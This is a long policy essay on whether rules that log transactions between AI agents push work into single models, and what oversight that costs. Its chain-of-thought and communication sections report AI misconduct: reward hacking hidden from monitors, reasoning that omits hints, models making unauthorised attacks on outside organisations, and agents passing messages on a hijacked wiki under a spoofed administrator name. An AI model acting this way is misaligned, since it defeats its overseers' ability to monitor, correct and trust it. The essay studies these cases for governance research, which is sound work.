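Whether replacing a group of AI systems with one model saves money depends on the number of jobs. Suppose the model costs $50,000 to train and then does each job for 50 cents less than the group. Training pays for itself after 100,000 jobs. If a rule adds 5 cents to each of the group's ten handovers per job, the saving doubles to a dollar and training pays for itself after 50,000 jobs. Such a rule would therefore push work into one model first in products that do the same kind of job many times.

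A logging duty could also make it easier to train a model to replace Agent C. A record of everything Agent A ordered from Agent C and everything Agent C delivered is a set of worked examples for that model. Agent A's owner sees these messages anyway, but if a rule made it store them in a standard format, it would have less work to do to prepare them for training. Contracts could forbid this use of the log, though a supplier might find a breach hard to prove.

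Some models develop something like a group discussion without copying one. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1. It often reads like a conversation in which people with different views ask questions, object and reconcile their differences. These conversational habits became more common when the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, which suggests that they help the model reason.

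This makes it more plausible that one model can keep some of the benefits of a debate. But all the voices come from the same model and see the same information, so they are likely to miss the same things.

### Where one model falls short

The clearest reason to keep systems separate is that some owners of private information won't share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that communication can add information only when the agents start with different evidence, as the agents of a bank, a supplier and a tax office might when they assess the same company.

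Even then, agents may use each other's information badly. In an experiment with an openly available model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for multiple-choice questions among debating agents. The agents did worse than random guessing among the four answers. So when data belongs to different owners, several systems may have to deal with each other and still produce a poor result.

Combining the data in one system saves money where the owners allow it. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of how agents handle several users' private information, a single system was the cheapest design, at about 8 cents a run. The calls that ran the centralised groups cost six times as much as the equivalent calls in the single system. The risk is that one system then holds information its users might have wanted to keep apart.

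Specialised tools are a less certain limit on replacing several systems with one. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) argues that a developer can turn some groups into one agent with a library of skills that it draws on as needed. This works until the library exceeds what the model can handle, and then the developer has to divide the skills among several agents. Kim and colleagues found that groups tended to lose more efficiency on tasks with many tools, which would instead favour a single agent. However, their largest set had only 16 tools, which may be too few to overload a single model, and the tendency was no longer significant when they allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

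Long tasks are difficult because a model makes more mistakes as its record of earlier steps grows. Starting a fresh agent avoids this, but the handover may lose something important. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) works out when it is better to use a fresh agent for every step. Suppose a fresh agent makes an error in 1% of steps, and an agent with a very long history makes one in 3%. If each handover adds 1 percentage point, the fresh agents' error rate is 2% and they will do better on a long enough task. If each handover adds 3 points, their rate is 4% and the single agent does better however long the task is. The paper also cites a project that completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps.

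A single agent can shorten its own history instead. Sourati and colleagues had agents replace their full record with short notes after every step. The prompts then stayed at about three times their initial size, rather than growing to fourteen times. Average accuracy changed by at most two points, though accuracy on the longest prompts fell by about three points. The cost rose by 20% to 80% because the agents had to keep rewriting their notes.

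How much it helps to have one agent check another's work depends on the checker. Kim and colleagues report that groups whose members checked each other's work made 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31% fewer in financial analysis. Groups whose members worked separately made slightly more errors than single agents. But in the later experiment by Sourati and colleagues, the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers that the three strongest models produced. With GPT-6 Astra, it sometimes rejected good evidence until the planner gave up.

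A verifier that runs on the same model as the agents it checks may accept the same wrong answers. A different model might do better, but there is little evidence yet. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in groups of web-browsing agents, accuracy rose 2 points on average in groups that debated and fell nearly 13 in centralised groups, but they measured nothing else. Another company also has less reason to approve bad work to protect the developer's sales, and a developer that moves the checking into its own system loses that safeguard.

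### The burden that would reverse the choice

The data-analysis experiment reports both accuracy and cost, so it allows a rough calculation of E. Suppose a developer uses a group of GPT-5.5 agents, which costs $1.57 a task and is right 58.1% of the time, and treat its members as separate systems whose handovers the rule covers. Running GPT-5.5 alone would cost $0.34 a task, but it would be right only 21.4% of the time. The developer would save $1.23 and lose 36.7 correct answers in every hundred tasks. If a correct answer is worth *v* dollars and a wrong one is worth nothing,

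E = 0.367 × *v* − 1.23

If a correct answer is worth $10, E is $2.44 per task, so the developer would give up the group of systems only if the rule's burden, minus any benefit from it, exceeded that amount. If the group makes ten handovers per task, that is about 24 cents per handover.

A fee of one cent per handover would change the developer's decision only for tasks where a correct answer is worth between about $3.35 and $3.62. Below that range, the developer would use a single agent even without the fee. Above it, the developer would still use the group despite the fee.

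But the developer could also switch to a different model. Opus 5.5 alone costs $0.60 a task and is right 68.8% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra alone costs $8.46 a task and is right 69.6% of the time.

| Value of a correct answer | E if GPT-5.5 works alone | E if Opus 5.5 works alone | E if GPT-6 Astra works alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 | −$0.50 | −$1.18 | $6.66 |
| $10 | $2.44 | −$2.04 | $5.74 |
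| $50 | $17.12 | −$6.32 | $1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is both cheaper and more accurate than the GPT-5.5 group, so E is negative whatever a correct answer is worth. The developer therefore has a reason to switch to a single agent even without a rule. If a correct answer is worth $10, a rule would keep the group in use only if its benefits exceeded its burden by at least $2.04 a task.

These figures are approximate. The accuracy figures weight the five sets of tasks equally, while the costs are averages over all the tasks. A wrong answer can also do harm as well as being worthless. The group had no specialist with a better model or private data, and adding one could make E much larger. Still, the calculation suggests that a better model can change E by far more than a fee of a few cents.

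A developer that doesn't own Opus 5.5 has to rent it from Anthropic, and a broadly worded rule might count each call to a rented model as a transaction. The fee would then apply to a single agent too, although less often. On one of the five sets of tasks, Opus 5.5 alone made about 7 calls for each task it got right, and working in a group added about 8 more.

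## Whether one system is harder to inspect than several

If better models are drawing work into single systems anyway, how much oversight is lost depends on how much people could read in the messages between systems and how much they can still read inside one. Tomašev and colleagues claim that networks are easier to govern, assuming that messages are legible and that a model's internal processing is not. The second assumption needs qualifying because leading models now write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language.

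### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A single model that produced the financial report might write that a filing gives revenue in thousands, convert the figure to dollars and compare it with last year's. Its developer can store this text and have a second model, called a monitor, search it for mistakes or signs of misconduct.

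In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, call monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". They argue that the text is informative on hard tasks partly because the model needs it as working memory for a long calculation. On easy tasks, a model can work out the answer internally, and the text may have little to do with how it did so.

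*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors given a model's chain of thought did better than those given only its actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

A transaction log contains even less than a full record of actions, because it omits whatever an agent does on its own computer. So for a developer, one model that writes out its reasoning can be easier to inspect than four agents whose owners reveal only what they deliver. Written reasoning helped in the investigation after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026. A policy specialist cited in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought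 was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

But a model's written reasoning can leave out important influences on its answer. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question, then checked whether a model that used the hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the problem persists.

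### Reasoning that never becomes text

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) studies two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing anything down. The other is controlling the written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words while still solving the problem, which a model could use to hide something from a monitor.

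They found that a model can do more without written reasoning when its base model, the version before later training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so usually makes models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the same relationship and calls for every leading developer to publish its own figures.

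The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning has changed within a year. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that they got worse with more training after the base model. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning, a large part of that later training, can make them better at it. They call both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on those tests and also finds that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

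A model's design also affects how easy it is to inspect. An ordinary language model passes its internal numbers once through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token, so a long calculation has to continue in the text. A "looped" model passes them through some of the layers several times, so it can do more of the calculation before it writes anything. OpenAI reportedly used this technique, also known as recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn, OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning.

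Developers can slow this decline or partly reverse it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that a developer might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but much less legible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But a competitor may not be willing to give up capability for legibility, so today's legibility may not last.

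In the financial report example, a single model may soon read a filing and pick out the revenue without writing down how it did so, whereas a separate Agent C has to send the figure to someone.

### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

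Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

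The 61% fall in how often words about hacking appeared would have been misleading on its own. As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The model may mostly have written less about each shortcut, so anyone who counted only words about hacking would have wrongly concluded that its behaviour had greatly improved.

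In reinforcement learning, a penalty on reasoning that mentions a shortcut leaves two ways to score better, which are to stop taking shortcuts or to stop mentioning them, and a model that merely stops mentioning them still collects the reward for passing the tests. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the general case of a monitor that catches only some violations. Suppose a model earns 4 points for doing a task properly and 10 for breaking a rule, but loses 20 if the monitor catches it. Breaking the rule pays on average if

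10 − 20*p* > 4

where *p* is the chance of detection, so it pays whenever *p* is below 30%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 15%. But if the model meanwhile learns to cut its chance of detection from 40% to 10%, breaking the rule pays even with the doubled penalty. Baum argues that more training can therefore make a model less safe, and that a better monitor helps without solving the problem.

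This is the closest evidence from AI for the worry that regulating only transactions pushes work into single systems. The penalty applied to one visible channel, but the activity behind it was still rewarded, and more of it moved to where the penalty didn't apply. The tax studies found the same pattern in firms.

But Google's result concerns training, and no company decided to evade anything. The model lost almost nothing by leaving a sentence out, whereas a developer that stops using Agent C has to pay the extra cost, E, of doing Agent C's job. A developer can also decide that the rule is reasonable, or that getting caught would hurt its reputation. So the result shows that this kind of displacement can happen in AI, but it provides very little evidence of how many developers would restructure their products to avoid a logging duty.

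A developer could train a coordinating agent to complete jobs at low cost, including transaction fees. Training would then reward the agent for calling other companies' systems less often, even if the developer had never thought about avoiding the fees.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, which would help most where the model's written reasoning is incomplete. A single neuron, a small unit of the network that produces one of those numbers, can respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers have built separate tools to distinguish them.

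Even if every neuron had one clear job, knowing those jobs would not be enough to explain a particular mistake. An investigator who knew that one neuron responds to revenue and another to dates would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combined to produce last year's figure instead of this year's.

Interpretability also requires access to the model. Anyone can study an openly available model, but to study a private one, outsiders need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to inspect it. Developers are unlikely to store all the internal numbers from every job, so inspecting a past job would probably mean running it again, which requires the exact version of the model and everything it read during the job.

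A developer has that access and can log everything its own model reads and writes, but it may not use this information well. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not secretly work against it. The reviewers objected that the argument relied on human oversight inside the company but described that oversight only in the abstract. They expected the volume of AI output to outgrow people's capacity to review it. They also warned that oversight stops being independent if AI systems help write the monitoring and logging software later used to oversee them.

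### What the messages between systems leave out

In one respect, messages between agents are better evidence than a chain of thought. If Agent D never sees the filing, it can analyse only the revenue figure it receives from Agent C, so the logged message shows the number D had to work with. A single model still has the filing, so it can write "$25 million" in its reasoning and use $52 million in its calculation. The developer can test for this by changing the written figure, rerunning the rest of the job and checking whether the answer changes, but a regulator can't do this without access to the model.

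An investigator still needs Agent C's records, which belong to another company, to learn whether Agent C misread a table, used an old filing, or followed instructions hidden in the document.

There may also be too many messages for people to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents producing intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives more cause for optimism, since AI systems leave logs and other traces that can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and other AI systems can monitor that work continuously.

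When misconduct is rare, most of an automated monitor's alerts can be false alarms. Suppose a marketplace carries a million messages a day, ten of which are part of a fraud. A monitor that catches 90% of bad messages and clears 99% of good ones would score 0.89 on the OpenAI measure. It would flag nine of the ten fraudulent messages, along with about 10,000 legitimate ones. Messages from a known incident are much easier to search, so a log is probably more useful to an investigator after a fraud than to a regulator trying to stop one.

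Encryption can prevent an outside monitor from reading what AI systems send each other, even when the monitor can record which systems communicated and when. For example, according to Google Cloud's documentation, some Gemini models return an error unless a customer's software sends back a "thought signature", an encrypted form of the model's earlier reasoning. A log of that exchange would include the signature, but only Google could read it.

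Companies will also want to protect trade secrets. Agent A's orders might reveal which companies an investor is thinking of buying, and Agent C's deliveries could help a competitor train a replacement. One solution is to log only a hash of each message. In a dispute, the parties can produce the original message and anyone can check it against the hash. Until then, a regulator can't search the log for errors or fraud.

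Agents don't have to communicate in words. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, works on those, and turns the result back into text. Researchers have connected models so that one passes its numbers directly to another, which avoids the delay of writing and rereading and can preserve detail that a short message would lose. A person would need interpretability tools to make sense of even a complete log of such an exchange.

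Models can exchange numbers instead of written messages more easily inside one company, because this requires access to both models' internals and usually some training to make their numbers compatible. Companies that reach each other's agents through an ordinary API normally exchange text or structured data. If one company bought all four agents in the financial report, it could keep them separate and still replace their written messages with numbers. An inspector would then find six handovers and be unable to read any of them.

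Agents may also exchange readable messages where nobody is looking. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. They made some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. A marketplace's log would not have recorded the messages on the wiki. They were public, yet OpenAI apparently knew about them for months before it disclosed the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes a section on unintended communication between agents.

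### Who loses sight of what

When work moves inside, people with different access lose different things, and they don't all lose them at the same moment.

| Observer | One company buys the four agents and keeps them separate | One model replaces the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator who receives only transaction records | Loses all six handovers | Loses all six handovers |
| An inspector who can demand the company's records | Can get the messages and all four agents' written reasoning | Gets one model's written reasoning, with no messages to check it against |
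| The company behind Agent A | Gains the reasoning of the other three agents | Can inspect the whole job, but has no separate deliveries to compare |
| The former owners of Agents B, C and D | No longer see the orders or deliveries | No longer see the orders or deliveries |

A regulator who depends on transaction records loses all of them when the four companies merge, so it makes no further difference to that regulator if the merged company later moves all the work into one model. The merger may help an inspector with access to the company, because a single demand can produce records that four companies used to hold. That inspector loses information when the work moves into one model, and loses more as models do more of their reasoning without text.

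The company itself sees more after the merger, because A2A used to hide how its suppliers' agents worked. Outsiders then depend on what the company keeps and chooses to share. Developers commonly show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on the full text. An investor who lost money because of the report would also no longer have the three suppliers, which had kept their own copies of the orders and deliveries and could have served as witnesses. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. With only a filing and a finished report, the investor would have trouble proving who was at fault.

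Moving work into a single system can help with auditing before release, which *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from monitoring a model in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer can test one model on the whole job before selling it, but no one can do that for four agents that belong to different companies, any of which might replace its model the next day.

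## What present laws reach and what AI companies do

A developer that does a whole job in one system can test all of it before release, but the law largely determines whether outsiders learn the results. The main AI laws impose duties when a company sells or uses a system, trains a very large model, or causes harm. No AI law now in force appears to impose duties only when one AI system deals with another. Combining the four agents that write the financial report into one system would therefore remove few of the duties companies face today.

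The closest thing to a transaction-only rule is that the law treats AI a company releases differently from AI it uses only internally. A company can reduce what it has to disclose by keeping a model internal, even if the model does the same work.

### What triggers a duty

| Law | What triggers its main duties | Status in early December 2026 | If one system replaces the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
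| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Offering a model on the EU market, with extra duties for the most capable models | Enforceable since August 2026 | The model's provider keeps its duties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Selling or using a system for a listed purpose, such as deciding access to education | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Duties continue if the purpose is on the list |
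| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, then releasing it, using it extensively inside the company or having a serious incident | In force since January 2026 | Duties continue if the model is large enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53, plus registration | Signed in December 2025, with a planned start in January 2027 | Duties continue if the model is large enough |
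| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product, including software | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Liability continues, with fewer companies to sue |

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and go into many products, takes on duties when it first offers the model on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then also assess and reduce dangers such as loss of human control.

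The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

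A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that it calls for providers to test models with tools attached and to consider whether AI systems might collude or fail to coordinate. The Code therefore covers dealings between systems, but it applies to providers because they supply a capable model, whether or not any transaction takes place.

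The rules for high-risk systems will require automatic logs of how a system operates, whether it contains one model or four. The list of high-risk purposes would cover a report on whether a person should get a loan, but probably not a report on a company's finances.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, if a faulty component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim against both the product's maker and the component's maker. Moving Agent C's work into Agent A would leave one company to sue instead of two. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so the investor who lost $2 million because of the report would have to rely on a contract or on national law.

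### Duties on handovers and duties on size

A few EU duties arise only when one company supplies another. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its outside suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an amendment from June 2026 that applies when a company adapts someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then share technical documents, explain the system's known limitations and give access for testing.

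If one company made both the original system and the adapted one, it wouldn't need to prepare any of this for an outsider. But the original provider can avoid the second duty much more easily by clearly specifying in the instructions that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk uses. Few companies would therefore merge their systems to escape that duty.

Other rules burden one large system more than several small ones. Suppose a developer could train either one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations or four specialist models with 3 × 10²⁵ each. The total computing is the same, but SB 53 would cover only the large model. The EU's lower threshold would cover the specialist models too.

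The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would have a similar effect. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A narrow tool that only extracts figures from company filings is less likely to be treated as high-risk by default.

These rules could lead some small developers to keep work in separate systems instead of building one large system. They matter less to a company that already has a model above the thresholds, because giving that model Agent C's job adds little to the company's duties. The largest companies may therefore remain free to move more work into their own systems.

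### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a company writes financial reports with a model that it never releases, and sells only the reports. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine how laws and bills from 2025 would treat such a model. They argue that internal models deserve attention because companies often give them fewer safeguards and more access than the models they sell. An internal model might be able to change the company's code or start a training run, and there are no customers or outside researchers to notice if it misbehaves.

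They find that the scope of the laws is often unclear. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Both laws also require public reports, but that requirement depends on release to a third party. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a developer's code and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model leaves the developer's custody, so it would not cover a model the developer keeps in-house.

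Kwon and Casper also object that the laws require assessments at particular moments, while internal models can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then keep training it on its own code and connect it to new tools. By March, the model could be much more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to report. Teaching it to do Agent C's job might be one of those changes. The EU Code calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what counts as material.

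The remaining gap is that regulators lack information. They can't request documents about a model they don't know exists. New York will require large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. Both states require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, but not the test results behind them. Under the EU Code, a provider must submit a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

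Regulators can learn about serious incidents more easily. New York's law requires developers to report them within 72 hours, and California's within 15 days. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also protects some employees who report dangers. Under these rules, a regulator would learn that an internal model had caused a serious incident, but not that it had taken over work previously done by outside suppliers.

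Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable systems may stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest. The worry about transaction-only governance is the same, except that the boundary is around a single system rather than a company. They establish that companies have an incentive to keep models internal, but they give no example of one doing so to avoid a rule.

### How far the EU Act reaches

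Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the EU Act can already cover internal use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) offers four ways to read the Act that would lead to this result:

- A developer "puts into service" a system that it makes available for its own use in the EU.
- A developer places a system on the market when it uses the system in its own business there.
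- A developer's staff in the EU count as users of the system, even if the company is foreign.
- The Act applies to a system abroad if someone in the EU uses its output.

On the last reading, the Act could cover an American company because its Paris office used an analysis that an internal agent had produced in California.

General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act, because the relevant article mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service. Apollo Research relies on a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, under which a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system. Companies nearly always do this, since a model needs other software for most useful work. But recitals only help to interpret EU law and aren't binding, so this is one of the weaker steps in the argument.

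The EU AI Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research thinks this exception is narrow (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). It might cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not one that helps to develop the company's next product. Kwon and Casper largely accept this reading, though they note that no one has tested the exception's boundaries.

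The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the duties for general-purpose models to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal processes. A company that used an unreleased model to write reports for European customers would therefore probably be covered. It is less clear whether a model that only helps the company's researchers is essential to a product.

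The Commission may soon have to take a position. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a research model for internal use only had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI Office's investigation of both companies and a dispute over whether the Act's exemption for research and testing covers such cases.

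*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. Even so, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

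By November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It could ask the same about a single model that had replaced several agents, so the Commission can already ask about the loss of visibility without a record of transactions.

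Checking the answers will be harder. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company has used.

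AI companies have to document more than they did two years ago. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all require leading developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. The paper proposes a common format for these reports and recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It also counts a released model as internal use if the company's own version has extra abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

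### Australia's framework for groups of agents

Australia's framework sorts groups of agents by how much governance their operators share. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, wrote it for the government's industry department, but it creates no legal duties and doesn't commit the government to any policy. They distinguish three arrangements:

- Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent.
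- Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules, for example in a marketplace.
- In an **open environment**, agents meet on the internet with no central authority.

If one company bought the four agents that write the financial report, the agents would move from federated to singular governance. Reid and colleagues point out that a single organisation can decide what every agent may do and apply every safeguard itself.

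The framework lists ten risk factors for groups of agents under one owner. For example, agents may misunderstand each other's free-form messages, or the information needed to explain a mistake may be scattered across several agents. A single agent avoids many of these problems, so a company could have a good safety reason to combine its agents. The combined agent would then fall outside the framework, which covers only failures that arise between agents and refers readers elsewhere for guidance on single agents.

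The framework also treats a rented model differently from an outside agent. If a company runs its agent on another company's model, Reid and colleagues count the two companies as jointly operating one agent. A law that used this definition would not treat each call to the model as a transaction, so the developer in the earlier calculation could switch from a group of agents to a rented Opus 5.5 without paying a fee on its calls.

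Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups about how they used agents in mid-2026. Many had several agents, but few had deliberately connected them. Coding tools were an exception, because some start extra agents to work on parts of a task. Companies that passed a customer's question from one agent to another usually did so once, with no discussion between the agents.

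The consultations covered a selection of organisations, so they can't show how common connected agents are across the economy. But if trade between companies' agents is still rare, a rule would have little of it to displace. A transaction-only rule today would mainly affect products that companies haven't designed yet.

### Why companies keep work inside anyway

Leading AI companies generally keep their most advanced models internal for weeks or months of testing before a possible release. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A model with such abilities is a good candidate for long testing regardless of what the law requires.

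Companies have other commercial reasons to hold a model back. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Such a model could speed up the company's own research. It might also cost too much to offer widely, and competitors could train their models on its answers. One participant expected companies to keep the large model and sell cheaper ones trained on its output.

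Other pressures favour release, since companies earn money by selling access to their models. The participants also mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting about new abilities. The interviews show what some researchers expect, but not what companies have decided or why.

California's SB 53 gives a company only a weak reason to delay releasing a new model. The law requires a public report when the model is released, so waiting six weeks delays the report by six weeks. The company still has to report on internal risks in the meantime. A company that never released the model would avoid the public report, but it would give up the revenue from selling access.

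Developers also supply more of the tools and agents used with their own models. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read and edit a customer's code, run commands and divide a job among several agents. Customers might otherwise have bought some of these tools from other companies. By supplying its own tools, a developer can train its model to use them well, fix problems without waiting for a supplier, and make customers less likely to leave.

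Doing the work in-house also saves the supplier's profit. Suppose Agent C charges $1 for a job that the company behind Agent A could do itself for 50 cents, saving 50 cents. A logging duty that added five cents to each purchase would raise the saving to 55 cents, so about nine tenths of the incentive would exist without the duty. The duty would change the decision only if the company's own cost were between $1 and $1.05.

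Some companies are moving in the other direction. Reid and colleagues describe a growing group of suppliers that provide agents as a service, sometimes with engineers who adapt them to the customer's business. An insurer without AI specialists can buy an agent it could not build itself. The supplier may do most of the work within its own product, so more companies could buy outside agents while each job involves fewer systems.

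Even when one company supplies the whole of a personal agent, the agent may still deal extensively with outsiders. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots, launched that September, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI can do the planning inside its own system, but the email service still receives the message and the shop still receives the order. OpenAI has a reason to build Dots this way, because people will pay for an assistant that works with the accounts they already have.

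Work could still move inside a single system without changing what outside services record. OpenAI's personal agent, for example, might stop consulting a travel company's agent and compare flights itself. The airline would record the booking as before, but no one outside OpenAI would have a record of why the agent chose that flight. Better quality or a lower price would explain the change just as well as a rule on transactions.

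### What would show an effect of regulation

To separate regulation from these other motives, researchers would need to find a change that coincides with a legal boundary. For example, an unusual number of models might have training runs just below 10²⁶ operations. SB 53's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so researchers could check whether companies behave differently on either side of that threshold. Both tests are difficult because few such companies exist and many don't publish how much computing they use.

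A change at a particular date would be easier to see. Suppose leading companies released 15 models in the year before a rule took effect and 15 in the year after. If the time that each model spent inside the company varied with a standard deviation of four weeks, the standard error of the difference between the two yearly averages would be

4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 1.5 weeks

A change of less than about three weeks could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview's six weeks alone are not evidence about the effect of a law.

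August 2026 is a particularly poor date for such a comparison because the EU gained its enforcement powers only days after the Hugging Face attack became public. If companies now test their models for longer, they may be responding to the law, to the attack, or to the models' growing abilities.

Differences between countries can be more informative, especially when a company explains its decision. In 2024, Meta withheld a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Meta had an interest in blaming the rules, but this is still good evidence that rules can affect where a company releases a model, though it gives no evidence that Meta moved work from several AI systems into one.

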